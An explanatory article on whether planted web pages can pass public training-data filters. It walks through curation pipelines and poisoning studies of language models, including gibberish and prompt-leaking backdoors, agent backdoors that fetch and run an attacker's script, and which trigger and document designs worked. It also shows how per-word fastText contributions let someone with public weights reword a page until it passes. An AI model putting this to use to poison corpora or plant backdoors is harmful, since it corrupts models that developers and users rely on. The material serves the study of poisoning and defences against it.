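# Planted web text and public training-data filters: can poisoned pages be written to pass?

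## What are training-data filters, and who might want to pass them?

Developers of large language models train them mostly on text from the public web. A common source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Raw pages contain menus, cookie notices, gibberish and advertising, and the same text often appears on many sites, so developers put a crawl through a curation pipeline. This is a fixed sequence of text extraction, language detection, rules, classifiers and deduplication that turns the crawl into a training corpus. Training-data filters are the steps that discard pages or parts of pages.

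Planted text is text that someone puts on the web so that it will enter a training corpus and change the models trained on it. Anyone who plants text therefore has a reason to get it past the filters. Several of the classifiers in current pipelines are public, including their weights, so that person can score a draft before posting it. How much this helps depends first on what the filters do.

### One page from crawl to corpus

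In an invented example, a woodworking club publishes a 900-word guide to sharpening hand saws. The page also has a navigation menu, a cookie notice and, below the guide, four visitor comments. One comment claims that saws from Tarvel, a fictional firm, never rust. The commenter works for Tarvel and would like chatbots to repeat the claim some day.

The crawler saves the page as HTML, and a text extraction program then keeps the readable text and discards menus, scripts and layout. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on text from either of two dedicated extractors scored at least 2.5 points higher on their core benchmark average than models trained on Common Crawl's plain-text version. The saw guide survives extraction, and the Tarvel comment probably does too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and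 colleagues (2026) replaced real comments in archived pages with test comments, most of which survived extraction. Advertisements that a script loads after the page opens are missing from the extracted text because Common Crawl never runs the script.

Developers usually detect language with fastText, a fast linear text classifier that averages the vectors (lists of numbers) of a document's words and short word sequences. It scores each page for English, and the developer picks a keep threshold, the score above which a filter retains a page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) set it at 0.65 in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) set it at 0.5 in *Dolma*, and even this lower threshold removed 61.7 percent of their crawl by volume. The filter keeps the saw guide because it is in English, and would remove a Turkish translation of it.

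Heuristic filters are hand-written rules that remove a page for a surface property such as length, repetition or missing punctuation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. These rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages with common spam phrases. Together with language detection, they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Developers write such rules to spare ordinary prose like the saw guide. A catalogue page with one saw model per line is more likely to be removed, because FineWeb's rules remove pages where too few lines end in punctuation or too many lines are very short.

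Text that passes heuristic filters may still be worthless. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish pipeline, lists gambling pages, search-engine bait and advertising as grammatical text that these filters miss. To catch such pages, developers use a quality classifier, a model trained to score how closely a page resembles text they chose as good. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were "good" examples, a mix of instructions with model answers and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and the other half were random web pages. A how-to guide looks much like the good examples, so the saw page has a decent chance of passing. The classifier scores the page as a whole, so four short comments under a 900-word guide probably change the score only a little, and the Tarvel claim is kept or removed along with the guide.

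A toxicity filter is a word list or trained model that removes abusive, hateful or sexual text. Suppose another visitor has insulted the guide's author in a comment. The builders of C4, an early public corpus, discarded any page that contained a word from a "bad words" list, so they would have discarded the whole guide if the insult used one. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first pipeline that measures the share of profane words instead, so a long page with only one might pass. Soldaini and colleagues used two fastText models, one for hate and one for sexual content, to delete individual sentences. The stricter of the two thresholds they tried removed roughly 30 percent of the text and generally gave better benchmark results, but they chose the permissive one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent, because they needed more text. Ettinger and colleagues describe a blocklist of adult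 sites for Dolma 3's web pages, but no toxicity classifier.

Deduplication removes copies. Ettinger and colleagues deleted identical documents, then near-identical ones, then long passages that recur across pages, which reduced their corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If a second club had copied the saw guide, only the version crawled last would remain. Someone who posts the same planted page on a thousand sites may therefore have only one copy in the corpus. A comment repeated under many different articles is harder to catch this way, because the pages around it differ. When Graf and colleagues tested document-level deduplication, it did not change how many of their comments survived.

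Pipelines differ in the order of these steps; in Dolma 3, deduplication comes before the quality classifier. A page that passes them all may still be left out of training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their cleaned pool by topic and quality score, and their final mix included 3.15 billion of its 9.67 billion web documents. They repeated text from the higher quality tiers, so a page's score can affect both whether it appears in training and how often.

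### Filters that anyone can download

The main filters with public weights or code are these:

- DCLM, the project of Li and colleagues, has a fastText quality classifier and keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages.
- FineWeb-Edu, from Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, has a classifier that predicts how educational a page is on a scale from 0 to 5 and keeps pages at 3 or above.
- Dolma 3 has two fastText models, for topic and for quality, with which Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers.
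- NeMo Curator is a curation toolkit whose quality filter, as NVIDIA's *Classifier-Based Filtering* describes it, separates curated text from lower-quality text much as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020.

Penedo and colleagues published their filters in response to secrecy among developers, who they say often treat curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets" even when they release the model. Li and colleagues were concerned that when two groups train different models on different data, nobody can tell whether the data explains the difference in their results. They therefore released a common pool of web text, a fixed training recipe and their filters, so that others could rerun the comparison and try to improve on the results. Soldaini and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the subjects that researchers need open corpora to study, so openness also helps people who work on poisoning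 defences.

Other developers then reused existing classifiers and labels. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus whose makers ran DCLM's classifier alongside one of their own. A developer who publishes as kenhktsui trained a fastText model, *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, on FineWeb-Edu's released labels. It processes more than 2,000 texts a second without a graphics processor. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports scores from ten fastText classifiers that trace back to four earlier projects. Sharing these tools saves honest developers a lot of labour, but it also lets an outsider with an ordinary computer score thousands of drafts in seconds against classifiers that real pipelines use or imitate.

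### What the filters were for

Developers adopted these filters because they raised benchmark scores. Li and colleagues compared otherwise identical models trained on differently filtered data. In one comparison, the model trained on fastText-filtered text scored 30.2 on their core average, against 27.5 without a quality classifier and 28.6 when a language model judged each page. They chose what share of pages to keep in the same way. At a larger scale, keeping the top 10 percent gave a score of 41.0, and keeping the top 20 percent gave 38.7. They also found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for picking good training text.

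Penedo and colleagues chose heuristic filters similarly. They computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse set of web pages and looked for values that were more common in the worse set. For example, pages where at most 12 percent of lines end in punctuation were more common there. This gave them sixteen candidate rules. They trained a test model for each and kept the three rules that helped most.

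"Quality" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* defines it as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a proxy for benchmark performance. Soldaini and colleagues think the word is misleading because readers may assume that a filter measures how informative or comprehensive a page is.

Nobody in this process tried to write text that would pass the filter. Much web spam is adversarial, in that someone wrote it to fool a search engine, and blocklists and spam-phrase rules do remove some of it, but the spammer was not trying to pass a training-data filter. A few hundred planted pages among billions would probably not change a benchmark average, so a developer who tunes by benchmark could weaken a filter against planted text without noticing. Graf and colleagues observe that current filters are "not specifically designed to detect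 adversarial injections", and Li and colleagues list safety as one of the ways others might extend their testbed. Selection by benchmark score does not provide certified robustness, the strongest assurance researchers can give for a classifier, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter its decision.

### The attacker

An attacker's options depend on their goal, how much text they control and what they know about the filter.

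The Tarvel employee wants to spread a claim. Someone else might want to install a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model learns from planted text and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the model might give nonsense answers to any question that contains a certain odd word. Others might want to make a model worse in general, for instance by planting false statements about which company built it. The goal limits how much the text can be reworded. A claim about rust can be rephrased in almost any fluent form until it passes, but a backdoor depends on its trigger, which leaves less room for rewriting.

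Control over text varies just as much. The owner of a website controls all the text on a page that a quality classifier scores. A commenter controls only a few dozen words on somebody else's page (the test comments of Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5) and depends on the text around them. Code uploaded to a repository goes through different filters. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, screened code with rules about line length, the amount of commentary in a file and the popularity of the repository. None of these people controls which pages a crawler visits or what a developer does with them.

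Attackers differ in how much they know about the filter. Those with white-box access know the most, because they have the classifier's weights. Those with black-box access see only its outputs. Black-box access is probably rarer for training-data filters than for, say, spam filters, because a developer has no reason to return scores to strangers. At most, an outsider could search a released corpus, long afterwards, to see whether a page is in it. An attacker who has only a published recipe can build a surrogate classifier to inspect and use in place of the targeted one. The surrogate is useful only if there is transfer, meaning that text tuned on one classifier also succeeds against another. Some attackers know nothing about the filter.

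Developers differ in how much they disclose about their filters. Anyone can download Dolma 3's quality classifier. Penedo and colleagues report that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 used classifiers to filter for educational content but kept the datasets private, so an outsider knows only the general method. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run every public filter but has no access to the target's data, code or weights. They leave open how much more an attacker could gain by exploiting what open projects disclose.

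White-box access to a filter also becomes outdated. Dolma 3 uses crawls up to the end of 2024, and the Allen Institute released the models built on it in 2025. Anyone who planted a page in 2024 could not yet download the classifier that the page would have to pass. Developers also reuse old crawls. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, and the next corpus may run the same pages through new filters.

### Surviving curation and changing the model

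The Tarvel employee needs the claim to survive curation and then to change the trained model. These are separate steps, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

The measure for curation is the survival rate, the share of planted documents still present after a stated filter or pipeline. Graf and colleagues place survival inside a longer chain and estimate the chance that planted text ends up in a corpus as a product:

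P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

The bar means "given that". "Injectable" means that the attacker can put text on a randomly sampled page, "captured" means that the text appears in the extractor's output, and "not filtered" means that the page passes the rules and classifiers. Because the terms are multiplied, one low value keeps the total low. For comments, the estimate is a small fraction of one percent of pages, which can still be a great many documents in a crawl of billions of pages.

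Whether those documents change a model depends on how many there are, how large a share of the training text they make up, and what training follows. Graf and colleagues tested this separately by mixing planted comparisons between rival companies into the training data of small models. The models shifted towards the favoured company, but instruction tuning, a later round of training on example conversations, removed most of the shift in the larger ones. Text of this kind can therefore pass every filter and still have little effect on a finished chatbot.

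In experiments, a standard way to build a backdoor is to train a model on garbled text that follows a trigger. But when Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase web pages, a cleaning step that some developers use, the garbled text almost always disappeared, while about two thirds of the plainly worded claims remained. An experimenter who puts poisoned documents straight into a training set doesn't test whether they would survive cleaning, so the result holds only for text that has already reached the training set.

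## How much planted text must get through to change a model?

Whether a filter is good enough depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model. A filter that removed 95 percent of planted pages might be all a developer needed if those pages had to make up one in every thousand, but it may not help much if a few hundred pages are enough.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's efficiency (how little data the attacker has to poison), its persistence (whether the effect outlasts further training) and its stealthiness (whether a person or program that inspects the data would notice). Whether planted text passes a filter depends on its stealthiness, but the large experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, mostly measured efficiency and persistence.

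### Getting data into a dataset

Most poisoning research before 2023 assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways an outsider could do so.

One attack works on image datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Their publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either dataset, which for LAION-400M is roughly 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy of that dataset and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60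 percent of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this to real users, and found none.

The other way works on Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia that are taken on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently.

Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. The publisher supplies a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, and the user's software rejects files that don't match. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking snapshots in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert the bad ones.

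Hashes don't help against the Tarvel employee. A hash shows that a file is the same one the publisher saw, but the Tarvel comment was already on the page when the crawler first visited, so filters are still needed to catch planted web text.

### Poison that outlasts chatbot training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Dolma. The models had about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the main experiments, 0.1 percent of the tokens were poisoned. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots through instruction tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

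They tried four attacks, and three of them lasted:

- A gibberish backdoor made the model answer with nonsense whenever the trigger appeared. After chatbot training it still worked on up to 100 percent of prompts, and without the trigger the model behaved normally.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In the models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written attack did on clean models.
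- Biased comparisons, such as a preference for one printer brand or a false claim about which river is longer, shifted the model's answers with no trigger at all.
- A jailbreak backdoor, which was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

Zhang and colleagues then tested smaller shares of poisoned text, but only for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor clearly lasted when poisoned text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

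In a corpus of a trillion tokens, even 0.1 percent is a billion tokens, or roughly 800,000 pages as long as the saw guide. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could plant that much. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia was 4.3 percent of the data for the model family Zhang's team copied, so the altered text would be about 0.27 percent of the whole. But the attacker would have to edit about one fifteenth of Wikipedia in roughly a day. Someone would very likely notice, and a developer who heard about it could use an older snapshot.

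### A percentage or a number?

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and attackers would have to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

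They used a gibberish backdoor again. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models of four sizes. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

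| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so it is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

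The number also mattered more than the percentage in smaller experiments with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The formula they fitted to these results is

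success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figure means little, but the dependence on dataset size is clearly weak.

Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models through realistic chatbot training, so nobody knows whether a backdoor from 250 documents would reach a finished product. In an appendix, they trained the German-switching model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did survive chatbot training, but it was planted with about a million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in 250 of these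 documents. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors survive such training inconclusive. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents, and they leave defences, including filtering, to later work.

### Backdoors that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied more complicated behaviour in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Their backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. This is much worse than making a model produce gibberish, because the attacker can change the script at any time.

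They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison at 0.1 percent. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, in the two rounds of training that Zhang and colleagues had used and a third in which the model practised command-line tasks that a program could check. Some of the poisoned documents were transcripts of an agent that encounters the trigger and runs the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change logs and forum answers, and stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. One kind of trigger was an odd string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear on that company's machines anyway.

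The plain statements worked far better than the transcripts. With plain statements and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and in about half of all single attempts. With transcripts, the 32-attempt figure was 3.2 percent. The odd string was a weaker trigger, with rates of 10.5 percent for plain statements and zero for transcripts. Larger models were more vulnerable. With plain statements and the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1 percent for the smallest model and 51.9 percent for the middle one. On ordinary tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents behaved almost exactly like clean ones, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning.

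The design that worked better is also the one that reads like normal web text, which makes it harder to filter. But it took many documents. In this study, a 0.1 percent share was about half a million. With 2,500 documents, which used the odd-string trigger instead, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. The backdoor never fired in five runs with 250 documents across the three model sizes.

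This result doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents in the two studies differed in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and those of Hu and colleagues about 200, so the 2,500 short documents held roughly as much text as the 250 long ones. Even with that much text, the command backdoor barely worked, so it does seem to take more text than the gibberish one. It is hard to tell how much more, because Hu and colleagues ran each low-dose setting only once, due to the cost, and the results are noisy. The same agent did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500.

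### What a filter would have to remove

If a backdoor needs N documents in the training set, and a fraction s of planted documents survives the filter (the survival rate), the attacker has to get N/s documents as far as the filter. A filter that removes 95 percent of planted documents has a survival rate of 0.05, so the attacker needs twenty times as many, which for the gibberish backdoor means 5,000 instead of 250. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

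| Attack | Documents in training | To plant if the filter removes 95% | To plant if it removes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Command, 1.4% of prompts, Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 50,000 | 2.5 million |
| Command, 92.7% of prompts, Hu and colleagues | about 500,000 | 10 million | 500 million |

Someone who owns a few websites and has a language model to write for them could produce 5,000 pages. If each page survives independently, 250 of them survive on average, so the attacker falls short of 250 about half the time. Just 500 more pages raise the chance of reaching 250 above 90 percent. Losses at other steps multiply the number of pages needed. For instance, the final mix for Olmo 3 included about a third of the cleaned web documents, which would turn 5,000 pages into roughly 15,000. A filter like this makes the gibberish attack harder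 but not impossible. Producing ten million distinct pages, however, would take a large operation that people would probably notice.

If a backdoor needs N poisoned documents and an attacker can plant M, the developer's filter must keep their survival rate below N/M. For a backdoor that needs 250, the filter must remove more than 97.5 percent of the poisoned pages if the attacker has 10,000, and more than 99.975 percent if the attacker has a million. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need "near-perfect recall", meaning they would have to catch almost every poisoned document. That is right for an attacker with many pages. But if the attacker has only 1,000, a filter that removes 90 percent leaves 100, which was too few in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

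Filters also remove honest text. If a filter removes 90 percent of honest pages, roughly as DCLM's does, and 95 percent of planted ones, the number of planted pages falls by a factor of twenty, but their share of the corpus falls only by half. This filter would be close to useless if the effect on the model depended on the share of planted pages. It helps considerably more if the effect depends on their number, although the attacker then needs few pages to begin with.

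### Does the argument hold?

None of the three pretraining studies ran its poisoned text through a filter. Zhang and colleagues added theirs to a sample of Dolma, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, after both datasets had been cleaned. The experiments therefore measure N but not s, the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimate with HalfLife.

The attack with the lowest N in the literature, 250 documents, may have a tiny survival rate s. The documents of Souly and colleagues consist largely of random tokens, and hardly any honest page does. Zhang and colleagues concede that a filter based on perplexity might catch their own gibberish, and the paraphrasing that Graf and colleagues tested would remove nearly all of it. If a developer removed 99.99 percent of such pages, the attacker would have to plant 2.5 million documents for 250 to get through. The figure of 250 therefore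 shouldn't be combined with survival rates measured on fluent text, because it comes from an attack that filters are unusually well placed to stop.

Fluent text is harder to filter. Zhang and colleagues expect their biased comparisons and prompt-repeating documents to get past most filters because they are in plain English and lack the usual signs of junk. Hu and colleagues make a similar claim for their technical prose. Neither group tested its claim. Hu and colleagues' documents all contain the same server address, a weakness their paper doesn't discuss. A developer might find them by searching the corpus for rare addresses that recur in thousands of unrelated pages, but a quality classifier would not, because it scores one page at a time. Pages that make false statements in good prose may not share even a detail like this.

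The factor of twenty also assumes that the filter would remove 95 percent of a particular attacker's pages, but an average removal rate is only a rough guide to that. A filter might remove 95 percent of a mixed sample of planted pages and none of the pages that an attacker had checked against it in advance, in which case the factor would be close to one. Pages from a single template also tend to pass or fail together, in deduplication as well as in classifiers, so a careless attacker could lose nearly all of them at once.

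The largest training set in the study by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions. The number of planted documents needed stayed flat over a more than twentyfold range of scale, which is good evidence that it will not start to grow in proportion to the corpus. It is weaker evidence that 250 documents would still be enough in a corpus forty times the size of the study's largest. The result provides no evidence about corpora in which developers repeat their best-scoring pages, including any planted ones.

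Finally, the fixed-number result comes from experiments on backdoors. A trigger is usually a string that almost never occurs in clean text, so adding clean text gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor. A claim without a trigger has to compete with everything else in the corpus on the subject. If thousands of genuine pages say that a famous firm's saws rust, 250 planted pages denying it may have little effect, and adding more genuine pages could weaken that effect further. Hardly anyone writes about Tarvel, so its employee might need far fewer planted pages. No one has tested this. Zhang and colleagues tested biased comparisons at 0.1 percent but no lower, and the other two studies used only triggers.

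## How does a public classifier score a page?

Whether a planted page survives depends on how the filter scores its text. DCLM and Dolma 3 both use fastText, which is simple enough that anyone with the weights can work out what each word adds to the score.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText as a faster alternative to deep neural networks. fastText correctly classified 95.7 percent of Yelp reviews as positive or negative, matching the best neural network tested. On other datasets it was up to three percentage points behind. But one pass over the Yelp training data took fastText 3 seconds and the neural network at least 28 minutes.

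### From words to a probability

A trained fastText classifier scores a page in four steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which in fastText are whole words, and looks up a vector for each word in a table.
2. If the developer has switched on bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), it also looks up a vector for each pair. A table with a row for every possible pair would be far too large, so a hash function assigns each pair to one of a fixed number of rows. Pairs that land in the same row share a vector.
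3. It averages all these vectors into a single vector for the page.
4. A linear layer turns the page's vector into one number per class by multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts these numbers into probabilities.

A quality classifier like DCLM's has two classes, which can be called "good" and "web". If the linear layer gives them the numbers z_good and z_web, the page's score is

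score = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = z_good − z_web

L is the page's logit. A logit of zero gives a score of 0.5, and a positive logit gives a higher one.

Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that the same classifier can do without the linear layer. Averaging the word vectors and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer to each vector and then averaging. Each word therefore has a fixed contribution c_i, and for a page of N tokens

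L = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N

A word contributes the same amount on every page, regardless of the words around it. Describing that contribution takes one number fewer than there are classes, so a two-class classifier needs one number per word and Dolma 3's 24-topic classifier would need 23.

Zolotov and Kung left word pairs out of their analysis, but pair vectors go into the same average, so the algebra also works for pairs. With pairs included, the logit of a 100-word page is the mean of 199 contributions, 100 from words and 99 from pairs. Replacing one word in the middle of the page changes three of these, because the word also belongs to two pairs. The effect of a replacement therefore depends partly on the neighbouring words. The examples below leave out pairs to keep the sums short.

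### An invented page of 100 tokens

Suppose the Tarvel employee posts a page of 100 tokens in praise of the firm's saws. The contributions in this table are invented.

| Kind of token | Number | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common words | 50 | +0.1 | +5 |
| Words more typical of ordinary web pages | 30 | −2 | −60 |
| Words more typical of the good examples | 20 | +0.75 | +15 |
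| Whole page | 100 | −0.4 on average | −40 |

The page's logit is −0.4, so its score is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. The filter keeps pages that score at least 0.5, so it removes this one. For the page to pass, its total would have to rise from −40 to at least zero.

Word order does not affect this sum, so a shuffled version of the page would also score 0.40. A document that contained the page twice would get the same score, because the total and the number of tokens would both double. Word pairs add some information about order, but only between neighbouring words, so a page with its paragraphs in the wrong order would score almost the same as the original.

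The score also does not depend on whether the page is true. If the page claims that Tarvel saws never rust, deleting "never" reverses the claim but removes only one of 100 contributions to the score. The score then rises or falls depending on how often "never" occurred in each of the two classes of training text.

Because of the averaging, a comment also hardly affects the score of a long page. Suppose the 900 words of the woodworking club's saw guide have a mean contribution of +0.6, which gives a score of 0.65. A 38-word comment with a mean of −1 would score 0.27 on its own. The guide and comment together have a logit of (540 − 38) / 938, or 0.535, and a score of 0.63.

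Anyone with the classifier's weights can see how much each part of a page contributes to its score and predict how rewording the page would change that score. Someone without the weights can still make a reasonable guess if the developer has described the training data.

### Where the contributions come from

Roughly speaking, a word raises a page's score if it is more common in the good examples than in the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues took the instructions among their good examples from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5. For the Reddit posts, they joined each question to its top-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the thread had at least three comments and the answer scored 5 or more. The web pages used as ordinary examples had already passed a set of heuristic filters. Nobody had judged these pages to be bad, and many were presumably fine.

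The choice of good examples made a large difference. The core benchmark average of the model trained on the filtered pages fell from 41.0 to 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and to 37.5 when they came from a mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each classifier was a fastText model and kept the same share of pages. Adding word pairs to single words mattered less, raising the average from 40.0 to 41.0.

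A classifier trained this way can learn any feature that separates the two classes, even if it has nothing to do with quality. To limit this, Li and colleagues deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from the Wikipedia examples, because about 90 percent of Wikipedia articles have a section with one of those names. For the ordinary pages, they used an extractor that removes more menus and notices, which they thought might keep the classifier from relying on such text.

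DCLM's filter keeps the top tenth of pages, so its score threshold depends on the pool. A score threshold of t corresponds to a logit threshold of ln(t / (1 − t)). If the top tenth of a pool began at a score of 0.3, the logit threshold would be −0.85, and the invented page, with a logit of −0.4, would pass. The same page would fail in a pool where the top tenth began at 0.7, because the logit threshold would be +0.85.

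Penedo and colleagues trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier differently. They had Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points for each criterion. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise have given higher scores to highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

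Running a model of that size over all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to predict its ratings. An existing neural network, which they left unchanged, turns each page into a vector (an embedding). A linear regression, trained on 410,000 of the ratings, turns the vector into a score. Scoring all of FineWeb this way still took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Although the regression is linear, the embedding isn't an average of fixed word vectors, so a word's effect on the FineWeb-Edu score depends on the rest of the text.

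On the remaining 50,000 pages, the small model identified those that Llama 3 had rated 3 or higher with an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that are correct with the share of qualifying pages it finds. It measures agreement with Llama 3, so it could be high even if Llama 3 had rated many pages badly. The filter also made pages about education and history more common, and those about business, entertainment and travel rarer. A sales page for saws would probably score lower than a history of saws, even if both made the same claim about rust.

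### What the classifiers select

It would be natural to assume that these filters find the web pages that most resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested this assumption and found it mostly wrong. They start from the score that a perfect classifier would give to a page x:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of drawing the page from the good set, and p_web(x) is the probability of drawing it from the crawl. The score depends only on their ratio. Suppose page A would come up 10 times in a million draws from the good set and 5 times in a million from the crawl. It scores 0.67. Page B would come up once in a million draws from the good set and 0.01 times in a million from the crawl, so it scores 0.99. The filter ranks B higher, even though A is ten times as likely to be drawn from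 the good set.

To see whether this matters in practice, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a large public web crawl, with classifiers trained on several good sets. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of the crawl. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most good sets, however, the models got better at predicting the good set's text at first and then got worse. They should have improved steadily if stricter filtering had kept selecting pages more like the good set. In two cases, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

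Nait Saada and colleagues' explanation is that part of each good set reads like ordinary web text. They divided one of the good sets into ten parts by classifier score. As they tightened the filter, the models kept improving on the top-scoring part but became much worse on the lowest-scoring one. The filter had selected pages similar to the part of the good set that least resembles web text. Selecting such pages seems to help training. In another experiment, they used a filter to build a good set large enough to train on directly, then used that set to train a second classifier. A model trained on the pages the second classifier selected reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the good set itself.

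They also checked whether the score measures how clean a text is in general. They damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, then trained models on mixtures with different shares of damaged documents. Models trained on the cleaner mixtures usually did better, even on damaged test text. They found no such pattern between the classifier's high-scoring and low-scoring pages, and think the score has more to do with style or subject.

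Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages. A planted page therefore needs only a high enough ratio, which it can reach by having little in common with the bulk of the crawl, even if it wouldn't pass for one of the good examples. The study used neural embeddings rather than fastText, and no real classifier is perfect, so its measurements may not carry over exactly to DCLM's filter. But the argument about the ratio applies to any reasonably accurate classifier trained to separate a good set from a crawl.

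One of their classifiers had learned to treat short documents as good, because the documents in its good set were shorter than those in the crawl. Choosing different documents for the good set didn't fix this until they also matched the lengths of the ordinary pages. A fastText model can't count words, since it takes an average, but words that are common in short texts can raise the score.

### Errors without an attacker

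In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of data as DCLM's classifier and read the pages with the most extreme scores. Many pages that scored 0 percent were well written, especially those resembling news articles. One was a report on companies that donated money and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many pages that scored 100 percent were meaningless noise.

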